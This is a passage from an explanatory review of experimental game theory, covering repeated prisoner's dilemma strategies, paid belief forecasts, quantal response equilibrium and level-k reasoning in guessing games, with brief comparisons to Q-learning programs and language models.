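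Their evidence about individuals is less convincing. Among 448 people who had been in the second situation at least five times, only 141 cooperated at a rate significantly different from 50-50. But with five observations, someone who defected four times and cooperated once would not differ significantly from 50-50, so some of the people who appear to randomise may be following a rule imperfectly.

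Romero and Rosokha asked people for their strategies instead of inferring them. At Purdue, 124 students used sliders from 0 to 100 to set their probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The computer then played for them. The five sliders allow more than ten billion strategies, but about 30% of the students chose exactly tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect, and another 25% came close to one of these.

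Most strategies included some randomness, as Breitmoser would expect, but nobody built semi-grim. The most common mixed strategies were softened versions of tit-for-tat. After a round in which only one partner defected, these players were more likely to cooperate if the partner was the one who had cooperated. Over the 60 matches, strategies moved towards the three pure ones.

When Romero and Rosokha applied Breitmoser's estimation method to their own data, it identified semi-grim as one of the most popular strategies. That is strong evidence against reading the estimates as descriptions of individual players. However, writing down a rule, as their participants did, may make people more consistent than choosing round by round. The most likely explanation is that most experienced players follow something close to a simple rule, with some randomness after a round in which only one player defected.

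### People and learning programs in the same games

Kasberger and colleagues put Q-learning programs into 12 versions of the game, with R at 32, 40 or 48 and d at 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run payoff of each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues. After every round, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

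The researchers trained each pair of programs until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds, and then recorded the next 1,000. They repeated this 1,000 times for each game. For comparison, they recruited 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam to play the four games that lacked human data, and they used data from earlier experiments for the other eight.

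With standard settings, people cooperated more than programs in all 12 games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest with R at 40 and d at 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and programs 0.35%. The highest cooperation rate in any game was about 90% for people and no more than 60% for programs.

The result depends partly on how much the programs explore. When they tried far more random actions during training, they cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people in the two games with d at 0.95 and R at 40 or 48. In many of the less favourable games, the extra exploration made them cooperate less. For example, with R at 40 and d at 0.9, their cooperation rate fell from about 40% to about 20%.

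People and programs also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with the highest R and d, tit-for-tat and grim trigger accounted for 83% to 95% of people's strategies. Programs hardly ever learned grim trigger. Many learned win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both partners made the same choice in the previous round. If one of two such programs defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas two grim-trigger players would never return to it.

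Other programs learned a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Two programs that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They can reach this pattern by chance during training. While both keep defecting, their estimates of the value of defecting fall, and if both try cooperating at about the same time, the reward R for mutual cooperation reinforces that choice. A partner who always defects can exploit the rule, earning 50 and 25 in alternate rounds while the program earns 12 and 25.

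Some of these differences come from how the programs were trained. Each program kept the same partner throughout training, while people met a new one for every match. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched programs within larger groups, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became their main cooperative strategy. The programs still cooperated less than people did.

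## Do players act on the beliefs they state?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players should decide whether to cooperate based on how they expect their partner to respond in later rounds. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn to forecast each other and best-respond to their forecasts will, under certain conditions, reach equilibrium, as Kang (2026) recounts in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. When people miss the equilibrium, paying them to forecast their partners' choices can help show whether their beliefs were wrong or they failed to act on them.

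### How to pay for a forecast

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) used a quadratic scoring rule, which penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Before each round, a student stated the probability r that the opponent would choose Red instead of Green. The forecast paid 10 × [1 − (1 − r)²] cents if the opponent chose Red and 10 × (1 − r²) cents if Green. The next table shows what different forecasts earn a student who thinks Red is 70% likely.

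| Stated chance of Red | Pay if Red | Pay if Green | Average pay the student expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 9.1 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The student earns the most on average by reporting honestly. If the payment rule didn't square the errors, the student would earn more by exaggerating, with an expected 7.0 cents from stating 100% and 5.8 cents from honestly stating 70%.

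A student who dislikes risk might still state 50%, which guarantees 7.5 cents, although Nyarko and Schotter saw little sign of this. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) let the forecast's score determine the chance of winning a fixed €7 prize, so attitudes to risk shouldn't affect the forecast.

Paying for both choices and forecasts can also encourage hedging. A player who has bet on Red in the game can forecast Green and earn something either way. Nyarko and Schotter limited forecast earnings to $6 a session, compared with about $15 from the game. They also worried that if forecasts paid too much, partners would repeat one action to make themselves easy to predict. Wolff and Folli paid for the choice in one randomly drawn round and the forecast in another, so players could not use one to hedge against the other.

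Asking for forecasts may also change how people play. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, choices matched the predictions of fictitious play 59% of the time without forecasts and 55% with them, which the researchers considered a small difference. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) found that asking for forecasts did alter play in a repeated matching pennies game with unequal payoffs. In the published version, the effect appeared only in early rounds and only among players whose own payoffs were strongly lopsided. Asking for simple, unpaid statements about the opponent's next move had no such effect.

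### Forecasts over sixty rounds

In Nyarko and Schotter's main experiment, 28 students at New York University played this game for 60 rounds in fixed pairs, earning 5 cents per point.

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| **Red** | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Green 40% of the time. Row's best response is Green if she thinks Column will choose Green with a probability above 40%, and Column's is Red if he thinks the same about Row.

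The students' forecasts moved by an average of 28 percentage points from one round to the next, whereas beliefs under fictitious play soon settle down. The students' forecasts differed from the fictitious-play forecast by about 25 points on average, and this gap did not shrink over the session. For comparison, two numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would differ by about 33 on average.

These erratic forecasts nevertheless predicted the students' choices better than fictitious play did. About 75% of choices were best responses to the stated forecast, compared with about 55% for fictitious play and the 50% expected from random choice. Rematching the players every round, which should discourage them from trying to outguess a particular partner, made little difference, and forecasts still moved by 22 points a round.

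Part of this movement is probably a reaction to the opponent's last move. When Terracol and Vaksmann gave people each of 12 games four times over two days without any feedback, both beliefs and actions were highly stable each time a game was repeated.

The forecasts were not very accurate. Students earned $4.26 on average for them, while fictitious play would have earned $4.43 and stating 50-50 in every round would have earned $4.50. But the quadratic rule heavily penalizes forecasts that swing, and the forecasts were still somewhat informative. Had students always best-responded to them, they would have averaged 4.19 points a round against their opponents' actual choices. The actual average was 4, because each pair shares eight points in every round. Ignoring a forecast now and then therefore cost a student only about a cent a round.

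It's also possible that players chose first and then stated a belief that justified the choice. Nyarko and Schotter point out that if players had chosen by fictitious play, their choices would have matched its predictions much more often than they did. That doesn't rule out other private rules for choosing.

### Why some experiments find more consistency

Agreement was much weaker when people played many different games once each. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) gave people 14 games with three actions per player and asked for both choices and forecasts. In almost half of the games, people did not choose the best response to their own forecasts. Their forecasts also showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices. According to the working-paper version, they seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when forecasting than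 when playing. For example, a player might choose the row with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent picked at random, while forecasting that the opponent will choose sensibly.

Rey-Biel (2005), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, found far more agreement between choices and stated beliefs. He gave 80 students at University College London ten games, also with three actions each, in which the two players always shared £12. Each game had a single equilibrium in pure strategies, and students got no feedback between games. Of their choices, 73% were best responses to their forecasts. They chose the equilibrium action 80% of the time but expected only 58% of their opponents to do so. The published paper, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games* (2009), also covers games in which the total varies.

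The raw rates are hard to compare, because a person choosing at random will best-respond half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. The last column of the next table corrects for this by showing how far each rate lies between random choice and perfect consistency. The rates are from Wolff and Folli's list.

| Experiment | Actions | Best-response rate | Random choice | Share of the way to 100% |
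|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| The same, with forecasts before choices | 3 | 59% | 33% | 39% |
| Rey-Biel's published paper, varying total | 3 | 65% | 33% | 48% |
| The same, constant total | 3 | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's students were no more consistent than Rey-Biel's, despite 60 rounds of practice in one game. The gap between Rey-Biel's results and those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still needs explaining.

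Rey-Biel changed three things at once. He used games with a constant total payoff, so players could not raise their combined payoff. He asked players how many of ten opponents would choose each action, instead of asking for a probability. He also wrote payoffs as small numbers of pounds, with no conversion rate. The constant total seems to matter least, since the rate at which players acted on their stated beliefs fell by only four percentage points without it.

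The games probably matter too. In two of the ten, one player had an action that was best whatever the opponent did, so choosing it was a best response to any forecast. In eight games, players could find the equilibrium by repeatedly crossing out actions that always do worse than another, and the best-response rate in those games averaged 78%. In the remaining two it averaged 51%, close to the rate Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found.

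Wolff and Folli suggest that people's choices often don't match their stated beliefs because they are unsure what they believe. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and draws one from it each time they need one. Someone who is sure what the opponent will do draws nearly the same belief every time, but someone who is unsure may choose based on one belief and then report a different one.

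In one experiment, 55 people each picked one of four boxes in 24 tasks, and won €7 if they avoided the box that a random earlier participant had picked. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 earlier choices. The best-response rate was about 68% and didn't rise with the amount of information, which surprised the researchers, who built their model afterwards to explain it. In their account, evidence that contradicts a person's first belief makes that person less sure, and evidence that supports it makes them surer, so the two effects cancelled out.

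The model was built to fit a surprising result, so Wolff and Folli ran two new tests of it. In one, they asked for the same forecast again after a seven-second pause, with no new information, and people often gave a different answer. In the other, they also asked people how certain they were. Higher uncertainty went with less consistency, even after the researchers allowed for how much people would lose by making a mistake.

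### Teaching a partner

Most learning models treat the opponent's play as something to forecast, but a player with a fixed partner can also try to change it. Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, looked for such attempts among 64 students at New York University. Each pair played a game with three actions per player for 20 rounds, then everyone changed partners and played another game for 20 more. Both games had one equilibrium in pure strategies, and no other outcome was better for both players. Crossing out inferior actions step by step led to the equilibrium in one game, called the elimination game here, but not in the other, harder game. The students also made paid forecasts of their partner's play in every round.

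Hyndman and colleagues counted a pair as converged if both players chose their equilibrium actions from round 18 or earlier until the end. By this measure, 17 of 32 pairs converged in the elimination game and 16 of 32 in the harder one. In many pairs, one player acted as what the researchers call a teacher. A teacher keeps choosing the equilibrium action while expecting the partner to do something else, and gives up money now to try to change what the partner expects.

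In one pair that played the harder game, Column chose her equilibrium action in each of the first five rounds, although another action had a higher expected payoff given her own forecasts. She switched to another action in round 6, the round in which Row first played his equilibrium action. She then went back to hers, and the pair stayed at the equilibrium from round 9.

Teaching failed in one pair playing the elimination game. Row chose her equilibrium action for ten rounds in a row, though it was the best response to her forecasts in only two of them. Column happened to choose his own equilibrium action in three of those rounds, but his forecasts never came to match Row's play. He would have earned 37% more if he had stuck to that action from round 4. Row stopped teaching after round 10, and the pair never converged.

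Hyndman and colleagues attribute most failures to converge to slow learning. They estimated how much weight each player's forecasts gave to older rounds, from 0 (only the last round counts) to 1 (all rounds count equally). Players in pairs that failed to converge averaged 0.85 in both games. Players who followed a partner to the equilibrium averaged 0.56 in the elimination game and 0.62 in the harder game. If a partner plays one action for three rounds and then another for three, a player with a weight of 0.56 expects the new action with 85% probability, compared with 62% for a player with a weight of 0.85.

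Teachers rarely waited long for their partners to follow. In the pairs that never converged, players made 22 attempts to teach, each a run of three or more equilibrium choices, and these lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In converged pairs where one player settled first, the partner followed about three rounds later. This comparison is partly biased by selection, since a pair counts as converged only if the partner followed.

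The strongest evidence for teaching comes from treatments that made it pointless or difficult. Some students met a new partner every round, and others kept their partner but saw only their own payoffs, so they couldn't work out which action to teach. The table shows how often players chose their equilibrium actions.

| | Elimination game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs, rounds 11–20 | 65% | 55% |
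| New partner each round, rounds 11–20 | 36% | 7% |
| New partner each round, rounds 51–60 | 93% | 6% |
| Own payoffs only, rounds 11–20 | 33% | 18% |
| Own payoffs only, rounds 51–60 | 49% | 24% |

Learning rules based only on past play don't use the opponent's payoffs, so they predict that hiding those payoffs won't change how people play. Strangers did eventually reach the equilibrium of the elimination game, but in a different way, by dropping one inferior action after another over about 40 rounds. In the harder game they never reached equilibrium.

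Making forecasts may also have helped pairs converge. When 20 pairs played without forecasting, 13 converged in the elimination game but only 5 in the harder one. With so few pairs, neither difference from the main experiment was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Players who try to teach their opponents appear to teach outcomes that benefit themselves. Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Terracol and Vaksmann with three equilibria, one a compromise and the other two each favouring one player. Nine of 17 pairs converged within 30 rounds, none of them on the compromise. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, both players could do better than the equilibrium if the column player refrained from taking a short-term gain. Six of 27 pairs kept to the better outcome until the last round, when the column player took the gain in all six.

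### Mistaken choices or mistaken beliefs?

A player with correct beliefs who sometimes picks the wrong action can look like a player with wrong beliefs. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, suppose Column chooses Green 45% of the time and Row knows it. Green earns Row 4.35 points on average and Red earns her 4.10, so choosing Red by mistake costs her about a cent. Anyone who saw only her choice would conclude that she expected Column to choose Green less than 40% of the time.

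Inferring players' beliefs from their choices can go badly wrong. Nyarko and Schotter estimated how much weight players gave to older rounds. The estimates from choices, allowing for mistakes, averaged close to 0, as if players looked only at the last round. The estimate from stated forecasts was close to 1, as if players counted every round equally.

But random mistakes in choosing don't explain all the inconsistency. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for noise in their statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that choices and forecasts came from the same beliefs. Wolff (2023) found that a model in which people make costly mistakes less often did not readily explain their choices given the beliefs they stated. People who change their forecast within seven seconds have noisy beliefs as well as noisy choices.

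Some apparent mistakes are also deliberate. A player trying to teach an opponent makes a choice that is a poor response in the current round but may be a good one over 20 rounds, so counting every such choice as a mistake overstates error in fixed pairs. Teaching can't explain the low best-response rates that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found, because people played each of their games only once.

It is harder to say how often teaching explains a poor response. In the first ten rounds, when fixed partners did not best-respond to their forecasts, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in the elimination game and 46% in the harder one. Hyndman and colleagues compare these rates with the one-third rate expected from random choice among three actions. But a player who isn't best-responding has only two actions left, so errors alone could produce a rate of up to a half, or more if one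 of the two is obviously bad. In the elimination game, the rate was 68% among players who met a new partner every round and so had little reason to teach.

Hyndman and colleagues also argue that pairs failed to converge because of their beliefs rather than careless choices. Players who never converged best-responded to their stated beliefs at least as often as other players did in the rounds up to convergence. But the equilibrium action was a best response to the non-converging players' forecasts only 19% of the time in the elimination game and 13% in the harder one, compared with 80% and 68% for players who converged. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a player whose partner keeps avoiding the equilibrium is right not to expect it. The column player who ignored ten identical choices in a row is better evidence of a mistaken belief.

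## Does allowing for mistakes make equilibrium predict better?

Nash equilibrium assumes that players hold correct beliefs about one another and always choose the best response to those beliefs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey kept the first assumption and relaxed the second in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players make mistakes, make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and know how often the others make them. In *Stochastic game theory* (1999), Goeree and Holt claimed that relaxing perfect rationality and foresight explains much better what people choose first, how they learn and where their play ends up.

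### The logit rule

The usual version of QRE gives each action a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), where λ is the precision. With two actions, A and B, this becomes:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × gap))

The gap is A's expected payoff minus B's. At a precision of 1, a player chooses A 50% of the time if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. At a precision of 0, players ignore payoffs and choose at random. As precision goes to infinity, they almost never choose the worse action, and QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium.

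Each player's expected payoffs depend on the opponent's choices, which depend on the player's own. A QRE is therefore a fixed point, meaning that if players calculate their expected payoffs from its choice probabilities, the logit rule produces those same probabilities.

The precision λ depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so the rule predicts fewer mistakes at higher stakes. Adding a constant to both of a player's payoffs in a column doesn't change the predicted choices, because the gap between the payoffs stays the same.

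### Solving the raised game

In the Nash equilibrium of the matching pennies game with one payoff raised to 320 cents, Row chooses Top half the time and Column chooses Left one time in eight. To find the QRE, we divide all payoffs by 40, so that 320 becomes 8, 80 becomes 2 and 40 becomes 1, and set the precision to 1. As before, p is the probability of Top and q the probability of Left.

Row expects 8q + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, a gap of 8q − 1. Column expects p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right, a gap of 1 − 2p. The two conditions are:

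p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8q − 1))

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − 2p))

The two equations have no neat algebraic solution, but a computer or a few rounds of trial and error gives p ≈ 0.843 and q ≈ 0.335. These values satisfy both equations. With q = 0.335, Row's gap is 1.68, so the first equation gives p = 1/(1 + e^−1.68) = 1/1.186 ≈ 0.843. With p = 0.843, Column's gap is −0.686, so the second gives q = 1/(1 + e^0.686) = 1/2.986 ≈ 0.335.

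The Nash probabilities fail the same check. If Row plays 50-50, Column is indifferent between Left and Right, so under the logit rule Column plays each half the time instead of playing Left one time in eight, as in the Nash equilibrium. Column will lean towards Right only if Right pays more, which requires Row to play Top more than half the time. Row does so because Column plays Left often enough to make Top the better choice.

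| Precision | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 14% |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |

As precision rises, Left becomes steadily rarer, while Top first becomes more common and then falls back to 50%. Top is never chosen more than about 85% of the time.

### What the students chose

Goeree and Holt also ran a version that lowered Row's payoff at Top-Left to 44 cents. The table compares all three versions with Nash equilibrium.

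| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Nash: Top | Students: Top | Nash: Left | Students: Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |

The Column players came fairly close to the equilibrium. The Row players chose Top far more often when it paid more and far less often when it paid less. This is the own-payoff effect, in which people play an action more when its payoff rises, even where only the opponent's play should change in the mixed equilibrium. In the ordinary version, where the equilibrium is an even split, the Nash prediction looked accurate for both players.

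QRE predicts the direction of the effect here but not its size. With 16% of Column players choosing Left, Top earned Row about 11 cents more than Bottom on average. For Row players to choose Top 96% of the time with a gap that small, their precision would have to be about 11. Column players lost about 37 cents by choosing Left, yet 16% chose it, which implies a precision of less than 2.

Mistaken beliefs could explain the mismatch. If the Row players thought Column was equally likely to choose either side, they expected to earn 120 cents more from Top, and the logit rule with a precision of 1 predicts that they choose Top 95% of the time. The students played each game once, so they could not learn what Column players do, but QRE assumes that they already knew.

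Language models show the same effect. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six of them the ordinary game and versions with Row's prize at Top-Left doubled and quadrupled. The quadrupled version has the same payoff ratios as the 320-cent game, and when the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies to it. This is weak evidence about why people show the effect, because nobody paid the models and they may have seen descriptions of the original experiment in their training text.

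### Twelve games and five predictions

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, gave people plenty of time to correct any mistaken beliefs. In 54 sessions at the University of Bonn, 864 students each played one of 12 two-by-two games for 200 rounds. Each game had only a mixed equilibrium. The students were divided into 108 independent groups of four Row players and four Column players, and met a randomly drawn opponent from their group each round. They knew both players' payoffs and saw the opponent's choice after every round.

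The researchers compared five predictions of where play settles. Applying their rules to the raised matching pennies game, which they did not run, shows how the predictions differ.

| Concept | How a player chooses | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Best-responds to the opponent's true probabilities | 50% | 12.5% |
| QRE (precision 1) | Chooses better actions more often | 84% | 33.5% |
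| Action-sampling equilibrium | Best-responds to seven of the opponents' past choices | 68% | 15% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | Samples each action's payoff six times and takes the one with the higher total | 64% | 16% |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | Is pulled towards the action that would have paid more last round, with losses counting double | 73% | 27% |

All four alternatives to Nash produce an own-payoff effect, but in different ways. Under action sampling, for instance, Row remembers seven of Column's choices. Top is worthwhile if Column chooses Left more than one time in eight, so Row chooses Top if even one of the seven was Left. If Column chooses Left 15% of the time, about two-thirds of samples will contain at least one Left. Row responds to her sample without error, but it is too small to reflect the true odds accurately.

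The concepts also differ in whether they have an adjustable parameter. Nash equilibrium and impulse balance have none. The sampling concepts have a sample size, which Selten and Chmura set at seven for action sampling, partly because of a famous paper on the limits of short-term memory, and at six for payoff sampling, because six fitted best. QRE has a precision parameter, and no theory determines its value. Selten and Chmura used the single value that best fitted all 12 games together, because fitting a separate value to each game would not have predicted anything.

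They ranked the concepts by the average squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. From best to worst, the order was impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) revised part of this ranking in a comment on the paper. After correcting some computational errors, they found that Nash clearly fitted worst and the other four did about equally well. They also pointed out that only impulse balance has loss aversion built in. When the other three alternatives to Nash also allowed for loss aversion, they beat impulse balance on data from earlier experiments.

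Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted that there had been errors but disputed that the four alternatives to Nash were tied. They concluded that the two sampling concepts do better than QRE and that impulse balance does at least as well as QRE. Both sides agree that Nash predicts worst, even after 200 rounds of practice. The order of the other four matters less, since Selten and Chmura note that three of them make very similar predictions.

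### Can QRE fit anything?

McKelvey and Palfrey's general theory of QRE adds a random error to the payoff of each action and lets the player choose the action with the highest total. The logit rule comes from one particular assumption about how these errors are distributed. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) that if the researcher may choose the distribution, QRE can explain any behaviour in any game, even when the errors average zero.

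Suppose Top earns Row 10 cents less than Bottom, but Row overestimates Top's payoff by 11 cents 90% of the time and underestimates it by 99 cents the other 10%. These errors average zero, yet Row chooses Top 90% of the time. Similar errors could produce any other percentage, so finding a QRE that matches one game's data is no evidence for the theory.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had already responded to an earlier version of this argument in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) by restricting the choice rule directly. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, an action must become more likely when its expected payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. The 90% example breaks the last condition.

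In the raised game, these conditions require Top to be more likely than Bottom whenever Left is above 12.5%, and Left to be more likely than Right whenever Top is below 50%. If Top were below 50%, Left would have to be above 50%, but then Top would have to be above 50% too, which is a contradiction. Top must therefore be above 50%, and Left between 12.5% and 50%. That region covers about 19% of all possible combinations, and the students' choices, 96% Top and 16% Left, fall inside it.

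A researcher can also fix the precision in advance. If one value of λ has to fit many games, or a value estimated from some games has to predict others, the data can contradict the theory. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) took a step in this direction by adding risk aversion to QRE. The combined model explained choices in a variety of matching pennies games very well. Its estimates of risk aversion were stable from game to game and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. The match with lotteries, which involve no opponent, would be a coincidence if the extra parameter were only making up for the model's errors.

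### Weakening both assumptions

QRE still requires correct beliefs, and people's stated forecasts are often wrong. Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium in 2018 to relax both of Nash's assumptions. It requires only that players, given their beliefs, choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones. Those beliefs may be wrong, as long as they rank the player's actions in the same order as the opponent's true behaviour would.

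In the raised game, M equilibrium allows the same choices as regular QRE, with Top above 50% and Left between 12.5% and 50%, but it also allows some wrong beliefs. For example, a Row player can expect Left half the time when Column chooses it 16% of the time, because Top is the better action in both cases. The Nash equilibrium is at the corner of the region of allowed choices where Top is 50% and Left is 12.5%, which makes both players indifferent.

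M equilibrium has no precision to estimate, but it can still be wrong. For example, it would have been refuted if most of the students had chosen Bottom. It predicts a region instead of a point, so 51% Top and 99% Top fit it equally well, and it doesn't predict whether raising the prize from 320 cents to 640 would make Top more common. The regions shrink quickly as games gain players and actions, so the predictions are vaguest in the smallest games. For someone who needs to know how often an opponent will do something, QRE with an estimated precision is more useful, though more likely to be wrong.

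### Thousands of generated games

Earlier comparisons of these models used small sets of games researchers had picked. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, generated 1,208 two-by-two games by computer, with payoffs from 1 to 50 cents, and had people play both sides. An online sample of 4,673 Americans made 93,460 choices. Each played 20 games once each, with a new opponent every time and no feedback.

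The researchers trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action from the payoff table alone. The network has no theory of games built in, so its accuracy on games outside its training set indicates how predictable the choices are. They then scored each theory by its completeness, which is its improvement on random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. The published article gives no score for QRE, but the 2024 preprint does.

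| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| QRE, one precision for all games | 76.5% |
| Noisy response to an opponent who chooses at random, with risk aversion | 82% |
| QRE with risk aversion and a separate belief about others' errors | 86% |
| The same, with precision and belief varying by game | 95% |
| Best model, in which depth of reasoning varies too | 97% |

Nash equilibrium predicts less accurately than its 22% score suggests. The other scores average two measures of accuracy, but Nash's score uses only one, the R² between predicted and actual choices. On the other measure, squared error, Nash did worse than random guessing. In most of these games, it predicts that everyone will choose the same action. If 70% of people choose that action, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points, while a 50-50 guess is off by 20.

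QRE's 76.5% is good evidence against the objection that it can fit anything, because with one parameter estimated on nine-tenths of the games, it predicted the rest far better than Nash did. But a model with risk aversion in which people think their opponent chooses at random did slightly better, and QRE with risk aversion scored 78%. Most of the improvement on Nash therefore comes from allowing noisy choices, and much less from assuming that players know how noisy everyone else is.

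The rise from 86% to 95% comes from letting the amount of noise in people's choices depend on the game. To see what makes choices noisy, Zhu and colleagues combined several features of the payoff table into an index of complexity. Choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were noisier when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, when neither of a player's actions was clearly better across the opponent's choices, and when the player's own payoffs varied more. In complex games, an action's advantage over the alternative had less effect on how many people chose it.

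They then tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new people, who also reported how sure they were of each choice. In the more complex games, people took longer (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure (0.24), though both correlations are modest. Several features in the index, including the variance and maximum of a player's payoffs, also rise when the payoffs are simply larger. Because precision is measured for each cent of payoff, it will look lower in high-paying games if people don't become more careful in proportion to the stakes. Some of what the index measures as complexity may therefore be an effect of larger payoffs.

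Letting precision change from game to game also brings back some of the freedom that Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok criticized. That freedom is limited here because a network calculates the precision from the payoff table, for games whose results were not used to train it. The 95% is therefore a genuine prediction, but it comes from a trained network, not a formula that a researcher could apply by hand.

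Zhu and colleagues also excluded every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as matching pennies. These are the games in which Nash equilibrium has the most trouble accounting for how people's own payoffs affect their play. Nobody played a game twice, so the results describe how people play at first. Selten and Chmura's 200-round experiments are better evidence of how people eventually play, but they cover only 12 games.

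## How many steps ahead do people reason, and does experience add steps?

In QRE, players hold correct beliefs about one another but sometimes choose badly. In level-k models, by contrast, players best-respond to their beliefs, but those beliefs rest on simple assumptions about the other players that may be wrong. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

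### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If the highest number anyone might pick is above 0, two-thirds of the average must be below it, so the person picking it would do better to go lower. A player can also reach 0 by elimination. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so nobody has a reason to guess more than that. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 44.4, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and onward toward 0.

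Level-k players stop much earlier. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15, ignoring the small effect of each player's own guess on the average.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 marks (about $13) a round. Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses and the average after each one. The average guess in the first round was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, and few fell between those ranges. At most a tenth were three or more steps from 50.

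These clusters moved when Nagel changed the target. With one-half of the average as the target, guesses bunched around 25 and 12.5. With four-thirds as the target, elimination rules out no numbers, yet guesses still bunched near 67 and 89, the level-1 and level-2 predictions. This suggests that people start from 50 and take a step or two, instead of eliminating numbers from 100 downwards.

Two-thirds of the first-round average of 36.7 is 24.5, so level 2 was close to the best possible guess, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

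### Lower guesses without deeper reasoning

In the four groups that played the two-thirds game, the median guess fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. People could have produced this fall without reasoning more steps ahead, because after the first round they could start from the last average instead of from 50. If everyone guessed two-thirds of the last average, the average would go from 36.7 to 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. The mean of the four groups' averages went from 36.7 to 23.9, 15.9 and 9.2.

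To measure depth of reasoning in later rounds, Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average.

| Steps below the last average | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess above the last average | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| 0 | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| More than 3 | 8% | 2% | 8% |

Two steps remained the most common depth, and Nagel concluded that the results did not support the idea that reasoning deepens with experience. That is a little too strong, because the share of people taking at least two steps rose from 51% to 81%. But by round four, the guesses counted as three steps spanned only about two numbers, so a small slip could move someone into that range. Nagel preferred a learning explanation, in which people who guessed too far below the last average go less far below it next time, and people who didn't go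 far enough go further.

### Allowing for a mixture of lower levels

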